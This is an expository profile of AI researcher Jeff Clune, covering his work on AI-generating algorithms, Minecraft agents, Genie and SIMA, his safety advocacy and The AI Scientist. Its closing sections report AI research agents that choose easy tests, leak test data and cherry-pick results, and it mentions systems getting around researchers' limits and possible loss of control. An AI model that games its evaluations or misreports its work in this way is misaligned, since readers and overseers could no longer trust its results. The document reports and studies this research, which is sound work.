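# Jeff Clune at OpenAI, the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind: his posts, his research direction and his views on researchers' responsibility

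## Clune's posts since 2020 and the idea he was hired to pursue

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist who works on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and above all on AI that improves itself. He is a professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a publicly funded research appointment, at the Vector Institute in Toronto. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. He started out in philosophy but left because philosophers do not get to test their ideas, he told Vorwerck (2019) in *Advancing AI*. He finished a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010, then taught at the University of Wyoming and helped lead Geometric Intelligence, a startup that Uber bought and turned into Uber AI Labs.

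After Uber, Clune held a university post alongside his jobs at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. On 6 January 2020 he announced the OpenAI and UBC jobs in one post on X (then Twitter). He had joined OpenAI to lead a large effort on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, and in 2021 he would become an associate professor at UBC, "where I will continue to lead the OpenAI project". Heaven (2021) reported in *Getting AI to create itself*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that Clune was dividing his time between the two that May. He had earlier kept his Wyoming professorship while at Uber. When he joined DeepMind in February 2023, he wrote that his roles at UBC and the Vector Institute would stay the same.

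The years below come from Clune's CV and the exact days from his posts.

| Period | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 3 January 2020 | Uber AI Labs | Senior Research Manager and founding member |
| January 2020 to 2022 | OpenAI | Research Team Leader |
| January 2021 to present | UBC | Associate Professor; Professor from 2024 |
| 2022 to present | Vector Institute | Faculty member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair, renewed in 2026 |
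| 23 February 2023 (announced) to 2025 | Google DeepMind | Senior Research Advisor |
| 2025 to 2026 | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation | Scientific Advisor |
| January 2026 to present | Recursive | Co-founder |

Some accounts say Clune left OpenAI in 2021, but his CV gives 2022. He was still there for part of 2021, since a UBC Computer Science notice from that year, *Associate Professor Jeff Clune joins UBC CS Department*, describes him as a current research manager at OpenAI. He had probably left by 27 June 2022, when Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, placed his future research at UBC and Vector and mentioned no job at OpenAI. The podcast TWIML interviewed him in 2022, and its biography of him also describes his OpenAI job in the past tense and does not yet list DeepMind. He therefore left between mid-2021 and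 late 2022, and his own CV is the best source for the year.

Sources also differ on the date of the chair. CIFAR's page *Jeff Clune* gives 2021 as the year of appointment, while the CV gives 2022. He may have been appointed in one year and started in the next, though that is a guess. Only the year in which the DeepMind role ended is known. SCAI's *Jeff Clune* (2025), a speaker biography for a Singapore government event, still listed him as Senior Research Advisor on 26 April 2025, and LawZero's page *Jeff Clune* still did so that September. Biographies can become outdated, so the later date is weaker evidence than the earlier one.

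His title at OpenAI also varies between sources, though all three versions describe someone who runs a research group. He is "Research Team Leader" in his CV and "research manager" on his website, while the technology news site VentureBeat called him head of the multi-agent team in February 2020. According to Heaven, he was working with the OpenAI team whose software agents had learned to play hide and seek, which fits the multi-agent label.

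OpenAI's reason for hiring Clune is clearer than his title there. "They hired me to pursue this vision," he told VentureBeat. A company spokesperson said the vision was in line with OpenAI's interests and with earlier work such as a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, but offered no opinion on Clune's claim to have a faster path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work people do. Heaven reports that OpenAI hired most of his old Uber team within months, which is probably better evidence of its commitment than either statement.

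DeepMind hired Clune to work on the same subject. In his February 2023 post, he said he would work there on AI-generating algorithms and open-ended learning. When he announced Recursive on 13 May 2026, he referred to the paper where he first set out the idea. He wrote that paper at Uber in May 2019, eight months before he moved to OpenAI.

### The manual path and the alternative

Clune (2019) begins *AI-GAs* by describing how nearly all of his colleagues work. Most machine-learning papers introduce or refine one component of an intelligent system, such as a kind of layer, an optimiser or a form of memory. He calls this the manual path to general AI and says that researchers must first find the building blocks and then put them together, a second phase that people rarely mention. His "very partial" list of candidate blocks has more than fifty entries, from convolution and attention to planning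 and theory of mind, and he asks how many others nobody has invented yet.

Clune thinks assembly is the harder job. A module may work well with some partners and badly with others, and anyone debugging a machine made of hundreds of opaque, learned parts would struggle to tell which one to fix. The more ambitious combinations he could cite in 2019 joined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Scientific culture is another obstacle, because it rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, and assembly might take an effort closer to the Apollo programme.

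An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start with little intelligence and learn both the building blocks and how to fit them together. Clune has two main reasons for thinking this could work. One is that learned systems have repeatedly displaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program sight directly. They then wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole thing, which worked better and carried over to more tasks. Clune expects learned components to replace the hand-designed machinery of machine learning too.

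His other reason is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm with no intelligence of its own, produced the human mind. Clune concludes that learning as much as possible is the only approach "we are certain can work".

That is a strong argument that the approach is possible, but a much weaker one that it is feasible, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. Clune grants this, and his research question is whether people can extract whatever made evolution productive and run it on computers they can afford. He thought, with "high uncertainty", that an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first. He expected the manual path to give society more useful systems in the near to middle term, since it needs far less computation.

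He also objects when people call AI-GAs an evolutionary approach. The analogy with evolution is in the overall process, where a slow, wasteful outer loop produces a quick, efficient learner. Either evolutionary algorithms or gradient-based methods could drive that outer loop. He says his objection is also tactical, because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and he did not want them to dismiss AI-GAs by association.

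### The pillars of an AI-generating algorithm

The 2019 paper divides the work into three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments. Clune later added pre-training on human data.

An architecture is a neural network's wiring plan. In architecture search, a program proposes many plans, trains a network on each and keeps those that learn best. By 2019 such searches had beaten human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had spent years optimising by hand. Clune spends little time on this pillar because it was the best studied and its main obstacle was cost.

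Work on learned learning algorithms is usually called meta-learning, and it has two families. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning keeps a standard learning rule, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An outer loop searches for starting weights from which the network can learn any new task of a given kind in a few such steps. The other family uses recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. The outer loop adjusts their weights over many tasks, but within any one task the weights stay fixed and the network learns through changes in its activity.

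One of Clune's own contributions here came out just after he joined OpenAI. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Clune and colleagues at Uber and the University of Vermont built a system called ANML, in which they trained one network to switch parts of another on and off so that learning changes only the parts in use. It learned 600 tasks in sequence and was "still pretty good" at all of them afterwards, he told VentureBeat. All the tasks involved recognising handwriting, so the test was narrow.

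Clune considers generated environments the hardest pillar and, as of 2019, the least understood. An agent learns only what it needs to succeed in its environment. Programs that play against copies of themselves have become very good at Go, but no amount of Go will teach them to drive or write poetry. Clune would rather have an algorithm invent the training environments than have people build the whole range by hand and work out the right order, which he thinks would be slow, expensive and limited by human imagination.

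POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, was his Uber group's first attempt. It trains simulated two-legged robots on obstacle courses, each defined by a short list of numbers that set how hilly the ground is, how wide the gaps are and how tall the stumps are. POET starts with an easy course and one agent. When the agent does well enough, POET copies the course, changes it slightly and tries existing agents on the result. It discards courses that are too easy, or too hard for every agent. For each course it keeps, it starts training a copy of the agent that did best there. Training continues on the older courses, and agents can move between courses.

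Moving agents between terrains helped them learn better ways to walk. Heaven describes agents on flat ground that settled into a half-kneeling shuffle because it was good enough. After obstacles on other terrain forced them to find new ways of moving, they could walk properly when they returned to flat ground.

POET could vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so it could never have produced a door or a game of chess. To remove this limit, Clune proposed letting neural networks generate the environments, since a suitable network can in principle produce any kind of data. In an early experiment, his team trained one network to produce images for teaching a second network to read handwritten digits. The images looked alien to people, but the second network learned to read real digits four times faster from them than from the real training set.

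The team could score that generator against a fixed goal, but a generator meant to keep inventing challenges forever has no such goal, and Clune admitted that he did not know what it should maximise. His best suggestion was to favour environments that agents trained elsewhere learn faster than beginners do, as long as the trained agents still have something to learn there.

The later addition was pre-training on human data, the stage in which GPT-style language models first learn from a vast body of text that people wrote. The 2019 paper includes an early form of the idea, suggesting that the environment generator might use the internet and set agents to imitate people in online videos. Clune (2023), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, a talk at MIT, said that pre-training would "likely be essential", and gave as an example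 Video PreTraining, his OpenAI team's Minecraft project. That spring he also said that human data could be left out, but that the process would then probably take much longer and the resulting intelligence might look less like ours. The two statements are compatible if the aim is to produce intelligence soon.

Clune does not think pre-training is enough by itself. A model that has only learned what people know is unlikely to contain a cure for cancer, because people have not found one. To find one, the model would have to act as a scientist, choosing experiments and learning from them, and he thinks it will need the other pillars to do that.

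The fourth pillar, pre-training, substantially changes the theory. In 2019 an AI-GA was something that "bootstraps itself up from scratch". With pre-training, it starts from what people have already written and filmed, and the models that do this best have architectures that people designed, so they came from the manual path. This is consistent with what Clune said from the start, that the paths would mix. Pre-training makes the scheme far more practical, but it weakens the analogy with evolution, which had no human record to learn from.

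### Open-ended algorithms

An open-ended algorithm keeps producing new and interesting results for as long as it runs. Clune likes a test that he credits to his collaborator Jean-Baptiste Mouret: would it be interesting to check on the algorithm after a billion years? Evolution passes because after 3.5 billion years it "is still producing surprises", as he told Gormely. Human culture may also pass, since each solved problem in science tends to open up new ones. A program that schedules exams fails because it improves for a while and then levels off. When Clune began his doctorate, he knew of no algorithm worth running for more than a couple of days. By 2023 he put the figure at months.

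Clune argues against aiming at intelligence directly because he thinks a measure of success is usually a bad guide to very ambitious goals. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two longtime collaborators, anyone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get nowhere, because every bacterium scores zero. A measure can also mislead by rewarding steps that lead to a dead end. In the MIT talk, Clune imagined a queen who funds only scientists who make cooking faster and less smoky, and who never gets a microwave oven because it came out of work on radar.

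Evolution got around this by creating new problems as it solved old ones. Once there were gazelles, cheetahs could live by hunting them, and microbes could live inside the cheetahs. An algorithm that worked the same way would accumulate challenges and solutions, any of which might be a stepping stone to something nobody was looking for.

The weak point is that Clune has no formal test for whether a system is open-ended. He says that people will know it when they see it. He would be encouraged by simulated agents that elected leaders or taught one another, and would lose interest in a system that produced more of the same. Because this standard relies on personal judgment, two researchers could look at the same run and disagree.

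Clune treats open-endedness and AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) as separate goals. An AI-GA built to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, could stop once it succeeded, and an algorithm that composed new kinds of music forever might never produce general intelligence. He pursues the two goals together because he expects general AI to emerge as the solution to a challenge generated by an open-ended process.

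## What he worked on at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In February 2020, a month after Clune started at OpenAI, a company spokesperson told VentureBeat that he would work on AI-generating algorithms, groups of interacting agents, open-ended algorithms, automatically generated training environments and other kinds of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The spokesperson would not endorse his claim to a faster path to AGI and declined to answer questions about the company's roadmap. So OpenAI was willing to fund his idea, but there is no sign that the company had adopted it as its plan.

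### From exploration bonuses to human data

Clune's team did much of its work in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools that give access to better materials. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch any of 107 items on command and looked for the best order in which to practise them. Their program tracked the agent's success rate on each item and chose the items whose rate was changing most for practice, because a rising rate meant that the agent was learning and a falling one meant that it was forgetting. The agent also earned a bonus for picking up any item it could not yet get reliably, even when the task was to fetch something else.

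With both methods, the agent learned to get 82 of the 107 items, against 17 for an agent that practised everything equally often and had no bonus. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time, which is a low bar. The team also reported only one run per method and published the study as "partial work". The project belongs to the pillar of generated environments but covers only a small part of it, because the program chose what to practise next, while people had written the list of tasks and the game itself stayed the same.

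The basic weakness of exploration bonuses is that an agent has to stumble on something new before it can earn one. The 2021 agents had shortcuts for attacking and crafting that made this easier. The team's next project, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), removed the shortcuts and gave agents the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions a second. With these controls, cutting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. The team put the chance of doing this through random play at 1 in 2 to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion.

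Clune explained the change of approach in March 2023. The team could have looked for better ways to explore, a problem he had spent much of his career on, but it chose to learn from the internet first, as language models had. An agent that already knows roughly how people play will try sensible things, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He said the project took about a year and a half, so it probably began around the end of 2020, before the curriculum paper came out. If so, the two efforts overlapped, and he was not simply reacting to the earlier results.

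Kanitscheider and colleagues had warned that a model that only imitates people will probably never do much better than the best of them. Video PreTraining therefore trains the agent first by imitation, then improves it with reinforcement learning.

### How Video PreTraining works

The main obstacle was that online video shows what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed. The team got around this in four steps.

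1. Contractors played Minecraft while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the video before and after a moment and infers which action the player took.
2. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000, dropping sections with logos, players' faces or other versions of the game. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of it with its best guess at the actions.
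3. A second network, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learned from the labelled video to predict a player's next action from the past alone. This was the model that could play the game.
4. Reinforcement learning then fine-tuned a smaller version of that model, with 248 million parameters, to make a diamond pickaxe.

The method depends on the labelling task being much easier than the playing task. The inverse dynamics model estimates $p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given every frame $o$ from the start of the clip to its end at time $T$. If the character jumps, later frames show the jump. The playing model estimates $p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, with no frames after time $t$, so it has to predict what the person intends to do. The inverse dynamics model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on recordings it had not trained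 on, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a model that learned to play directly from the contractors. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play would have been enough.

The agent played poorly when trained only by imitation. It could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A diamond pickaxe was far harder to make. A proficient person usually needs more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions, and the agent had ten minutes per game. The team first trained it further on videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

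The agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. It did better than people on the earlier steps, making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games (57% for people) and finding diamonds in almost 20% (15% for people). A network trained from scratch with the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably. This comparison is the best evidence from Clune's time at OpenAI for the fourth pillar, pre-training on human data.

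Video PreTraining was still far from an AI-generating algorithm. People chose the goal, set the rewards and designed the network, and they used an existing game. Baker and colleagues believe the method would work in any field with plenty of free video, such as computer use, but they tested it only in Minecraft, one of the world's most widely played games.

### Genie and the generated world

At DeepMind, Clune advised on projects closer to the pillar of generated environments. He had proposed in 2019 that a neural network could generate the worlds in which agents train, and Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) built such a network in *Genie*. Genie is a world model, which generates an environment and predicts how it changes when someone acts in it. It turns a single photograph, drawing or computer-generated picture into a simple, playable two-dimensional game. It has 11 billion parameters,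 and the team trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level.

Genie learns its own set of actions from this video, which has no action labels, without using an inverse dynamics model trained on contractors' keypresses. It does this by training two networks together. An encoder takes the video so far and the next frame, and encodes the change between them as one of only eight codes. A decoder takes the video so far and the code, but not the next frame, and reconstructs that frame. It can do this well only if the code captures the most important change, which in a platform game is often the character's movement, so the eight codes end up working like buttons on a game controller.

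A Genie player chooses one of the codes at each step, and a much larger network generates the next frame. The codes have no names, so the player has to learn what each one does by trying it, as with an unfamiliar game controller. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one starting picture to another.

Video PreTraining produces an agent that plays a game, while Genie generates worlds to play in. Video PreTraining needs recorded keypresses from the game in question, but its agent can then play that game directly. Genie needs no recorded keypresses and could learn from hundreds of games, but its action codes, such as "number five", don't correspond to any game's real controls. Translating the codes into real actions takes little data. In CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, 200 labelled examples were enough for an agent trained on Genie's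 codes to match one trained on the true actions.

The first Genie was of little use for training agents because it generated only about one frame a second and had a memory of just 16 frames. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds with keyboard and mouse controls. These worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. DeepMind did not disclose the model's size or how much video it was trained on. The team wanted future agents to train in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds", which is very close to what Clune had called for in 2019.

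### SIMA and an agent that sets its own tasks

DeepMind's SIMA project built agents that could act in such worlds. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on recordings of people playing commercial video games and using research simulations. The agent sees only the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in plain language. It succeeded at 34% of a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, compared with 60% for experienced players. Across all the environments tested, it did 67% better on average than agents trained on only one of them. SIMA mainly belongs to the pillar of human data, as Video PreTraining did, but it uses many games instead of one.

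*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a new version of the agent, built around Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini, that can improve without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable. The agent attempts the task, another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on its scored attempts.

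The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game left out of the agent's earlier training. The agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and all of them by the end. Gemini provided both the training scores and the final marks, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini scores highly. In a separate, more convincing test, researchers gave the improved agent instructions by hand. Within an hour it had built a shelter and progressed much further through the game than the original agent.

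The team then ran the same process inside Genie 3, a later world model. After practising in generated city scenes, the agent also did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. The SIMA Team describes this as the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a "universal world model", and credits Clune's 2019 paper with suggesting the approach. "Universal" is too strong for a test that mostly involved finding and walking to objects. The work is still the clearest link between his theory and a DeepMind system, because it combines generated worlds, generated tasks and a model trained on human data. People designed the architecture and the learning algorithm, so the theory's other two pillars are missing.

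### What the author lists show

The publications describe Clune's part in these projects very differently.

| Project | Main pillar | Clune's part, according to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft curriculum, 2021 | Generated environments | One of three people who conceived and guided the project and wrote the paper |
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | Human data | One of the four original team members; the whole team worked on it full time for over six months |
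| Genie, 2024 | Generated environments | "Technical advice, strategic advice" |
| SIMA, 2024 | Human data | Named in a long alphabetical list of authors |
| Genie 2, 2024 | Generated environments | One of a group who "gave advice" |
| SIMA 2, 2025 | Human data and generated environments | Named in an alphabetical team list that gives no roles |

At OpenAI he clearly did and led the research. His influence at DeepMind is much harder to judge, because a list of authors doesn't show whether an advisor's suggestion redirected a project or made no difference. Bruce and colleagues credit the concept of Genie to three other people: Ashley Edwards, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel.

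The papers also don't show that Clune influenced DeepMind's strategy. When he joined in February 2023, he called the company a leader in AI-generating algorithms and open-ended learning, so he was joining work already under way.

### How his predictions have held up

Clune has made two claims about research direction that can now be partly tested. He told VentureBeat in 2020 that AI-generating algorithms were a path to AGI that "will ultimately be faster". In March 2023 he said that GPT-style models would not be enough alone, but that using them inside an AI-generating algorithm might bring success decades sooner. Because training a full-size model to test every new design would cost too much, he said AI could run small experiments, as human researchers do, and try only the most promising ideas at larger scale.

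AI companies now use AI for much of this work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, AI agents in these companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, relays a report that AI wrote 80% of the codebase behind Claude, Anthropic's model. That figure doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from AI.

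Full automation of AI research is now an open goal. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to achieve it. ABC News (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported in September that leading labs thought self-improving AI was near. Outsiders can't easily check how close the labs are, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, calls even a partial view of this work rare. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets out experts' disagreements over how far the automation could go.

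One reading is that the labs have come to share Clune's view. In 2019 he argued that AI should take over designing AI. AI agents now do part of that job, and their work goes into the next generation of models. On this reading, his 2023 claim also holds up, because an agent that runs experiments and acts on the results does more than predict text, and language models made such agents possible.

The other reading is that the labs reached this point mainly by scaling up models trained on human data. People designed those models, and no open-ended process had to discover intelligence from scratch. The agents in effect act as very fast assistants on the manual path, looking for better components while people choose among the results. Clune's own later systems also depend on pre-trained language models. They include The AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to paper, and the Darwin Gödel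 Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

The second reading better explains how the labs reached this point, and it counts against the 2020 claim in its original form. The AI-generating algorithm Clune described then had no pillar for human data, and the manual path produced capable general models first. However, he had expected the manual path to give more useful systems in the near to middle term, and the word "ultimately" leaves the final result open, which also makes the claim very hard to disprove.

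The 2023 claim has held up better, but it was safer because GPT-4 was already out and Clune could see how much pre-training had achieved. Neither claim is evidence that he changed what the labs did. They had their own strong reasons to automate expensive research, and people had been discussing self-improving machines for decades.

The balance could still shift towards the first reading, but only if AI began choosing what to study and new models improved mainly through architectures and learning algorithms that AI had found, more than through extra data and computing power. The AI Security Institute still assigns the choice of research priorities to people.

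## What he says researchers owe, and what he has done from a university

People still choose what AI research to pursue, and Clune thinks they should take responsibility for the results. His statements and practice suggest he thinks researchers have three duties, though he has not listed them together. They should consider the consequences of their work, tell the public and governments about risks, and be open about what AI did in their research. The evidence for the first duty is mostly a remark in an interview. The evidence for the second is a policy paper and several advisory roles, and the evidence for the third is a large experiment.

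### A Hippocratic oath for AI researchers

At the end of a podcast interview in March 2023, a month after he joined DeepMind, Clune said that machine-learning researchers have tremendous power and should all take something like a Hippocratic oath, the doctor's promise to help patients and do them no harm. He said they should also be humble about "unknown unknowns" and take their individual responsibility seriously. He addressed this to "everybody in our field", including people in companies, labs, clinics and startups.

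Earlier in the same interview he had stood by his forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. He said society needed to think deeply about "whether we should do this", how fast and how safely. That wording leaves open the possibility of not building AGI at all. An oath can't settle that question, because when one researcher refuses to do the work, others can still do it.

Clune had raised similar concerns in 2021, when he told Heaven that most people in machine learning "don't ever really talk about our overall path to extremely powerful AI". He also stressed thinking about ethics from the start. Networks designed by AI may be even harder to understand than today's, which would make it harder to check them for bias or rule out bad behaviour.

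It is less clear what the oath would require when a result is both useful and dangerous. A doctor usually knows which patient a treatment might harm, but a researcher who publishes an algorithm doesn't know who will use it. On a strict reading, the researcher should stop unless there is good evidence that serious harm is unlikely, while on a looser one the researcher may go on but has to look for possible harms and reduce them. Clune probably meant the looser reading, since he asked his colleagues to build things "as safely as possible", which assumes that they will go on building. But almost any project could pass under that reading, because the researchers would be judging their own work.

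Open-ended research makes this even harder because it aims to produce things nobody expected. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), with Clune as last author, collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. They argue that the same learning process leads both to real discoveries and to ways around the limits that researchers set. Researchers seldom document such surprises formally and mostly pass them on as amusing stories or warnings. This suggests a more practical version of the oath. Since nobody can foresee every consequence, researchers could promise to write down what surprised them so that others know what to look for.

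### Warning the public and advising governments

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in Science, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Clune and 22 colleagues set out what they want from companies and governments. They warn that companies are racing to build AI that can pursue goals by itself. Training rewards rarely capture everything the designers want, so a system may learn the wrong goals, and people could permanently lose control of one that is capable enough.

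Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, so Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on AI's capabilities, but give no calculation for the one-third figure. If a third went to safety and the rest to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities.

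They want companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what a company will do if its AI has a particular dangerous ability. Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as in aviation.

Governments would need expert institutions that can act quickly. These would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Developers and owners would be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Governments should be ready to license or stop the development of exceptionally capable systems.

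Bengio and colleagues want the strictest rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and to relax if progress slows. This is their reply to the fair objection that the plan would impose real burdens now because of systems that may not arrive for decades, if ever. A safety case is also easier to make for a weak system. They answer the related complaint that talk of future disasters distracts from present harms, such as discrimination, by arguing that the two often have similar causes and solutions.

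The automatic rules are a good answer to uncertainty about timing because they reduce the harm from a wrong forecast, but they depend on measuring what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues concede that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they recommend large safety margins. With those margins, strict rules would sometimes apply to harmless systems.

The paper's disclosures list Clune's role at DeepMind, so he was publicly calling for binding rules on a company he advised. The role did not keep him quiet in public, but the disclosures don't show what he told the company in private.

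He has also advised governments and institutions. According to his CV, Clune chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee from 2024 to 2025. In 2024 a senior Canadian official and Bengio invited him to join the Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, which advises the government on AI's risks and regulation. He has served on it since 2025. In 2023 he commented on Canadian plans for AI safety regulation and on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and had a private conversation about regulation with Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader. This work shows that governments wanted his advice, but not what he recommended or whether they acted on it. He also wrote for the general public in 2023, warning in Maclean's that AI would help fraudsters deceive people on a new scale.

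He was also a scientific advisor to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Its main project, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Clune's own research goes in a very different direction, towards agents that choose experiments and act on the results. His advisory role ended in 2026, the year he co-founded Recursive, and his CV gives no reason.

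### The AI Scientist, from idea to paper

The duty to be open about AI's part in research became a practical problem for Clune with The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up. He built it with Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and researchers at Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the system. It works in four phases and gives each job to an existing language model rather than a specially trained one.

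1. **Ideas.** Given a broad topic, the system proposes research directions, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for experiments. It searches the scientific literature and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
2. **Experiments.** One version of the system modifies code that people have supplied, while a later one writes its own. The later version tries many variations in parallel, repairs some that crash and builds on the most promising. It starts with a basic test, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
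3. **Writing.** The system turns its notes and graphs into a conference-style paper and looks for earlier work to cite. A model that can read images checks the figures.
4. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into one decision.

The later version takes between several hours and more than 15 hours to produce a paper.

To see how people would judge the results, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to this in advance, and UBC's research ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. They could opt out of reviewing any paper that might have come from AI.

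One paper received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about the limits of deep learning.

The team withdrew all three papers, as it had decided before seeing any scores. Lu and colleagues say they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed how to disclose and evaluate it.

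The result is real but modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked out the most promising work at each stage, although they didn't edit it. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, but among many others and at greater cost. One success in three is therefore not the success rate of the system's papers in general. In UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), Clune says that AI had gone through the whole research process "on its own". This fairly describes the work on each paper, but people chose which papers to submit.

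### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

Lu and colleagues also report that newer language models write better papers, which they take as a sign that the system will keep improving. Their evidence is scores from the Automated Reviewer, so the finding depends on how accurately that program scores papers.

The team compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR, using balanced accuracy. This is the average of two success rates, one on papers the conference accepted and one on papers it rejected:

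$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{FPR})\right]$$

FNR is the share of good papers wrongly rejected and FPR is the share of bad papers wrongly accepted, taking the conference's decisions as correct. The program scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The comparison is approximate because the program and the human reviewers judged different papers.

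The totals are similar, but the program wrongly accepted more bad papers than human reviewers did (45% against 17%) and wrongly rejected fewer good ones (17% against 52%). Among papers from 2025, which the program's model could not have seen in training, it wrongly accepted 52% of the bad ones.

The program is therefore much more lenient than people. That doesn't refute the finding about newer models, since it is equally lenient towards papers from old and new models. But it would be poor at filtering out weak papers, and a flood of those is one of the main dangers of automating research.

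### Disclosure, weak papers and dishonest agents

Sakana AI says that developing the technology responsibly includes telling the public that AI can write papers, some as good as human work. It watermarks the papers its system writes and recommends that others do the same. Vector Institute's article about the project, *The AI Scientist* (2026), also carries a notice that AI drafted the text and people edited it.

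Disclosing where a paper came from doesn't show whether it is sound. Lu and colleagues list common faults in the system's papers, including undeveloped ideas, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations. They also warn that such systems could overwhelm peer review, inflate people's credentials, use others' ideas without credit or run dangerous experiments. The worry about peer review is now widespread. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), for example, calls for new ways to sustain peer review and says that how to check AI-generated ideas is the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

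Some faults are hard to see in the finished paper. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested the later version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. It found that the systems chose easier tests over representative ones, misused measures of success and let test data leak into training, which makes a method look better than it is. The systems also selected results after seeing them.

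Nihar Shah, who like Kasirzadeh works at Carnegie Mellon University, presented research on the same two systems in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) carries a report that the systems can "stealthily violate norms of research integrity". Because both researchers studied the same systems at the same university, their findings are best treated as one body of evidence. If the software runs many experiments and reports only the best, the paper misleads its readers, so the work can be "dishonest" even if the software does not intend to deceive anyone.

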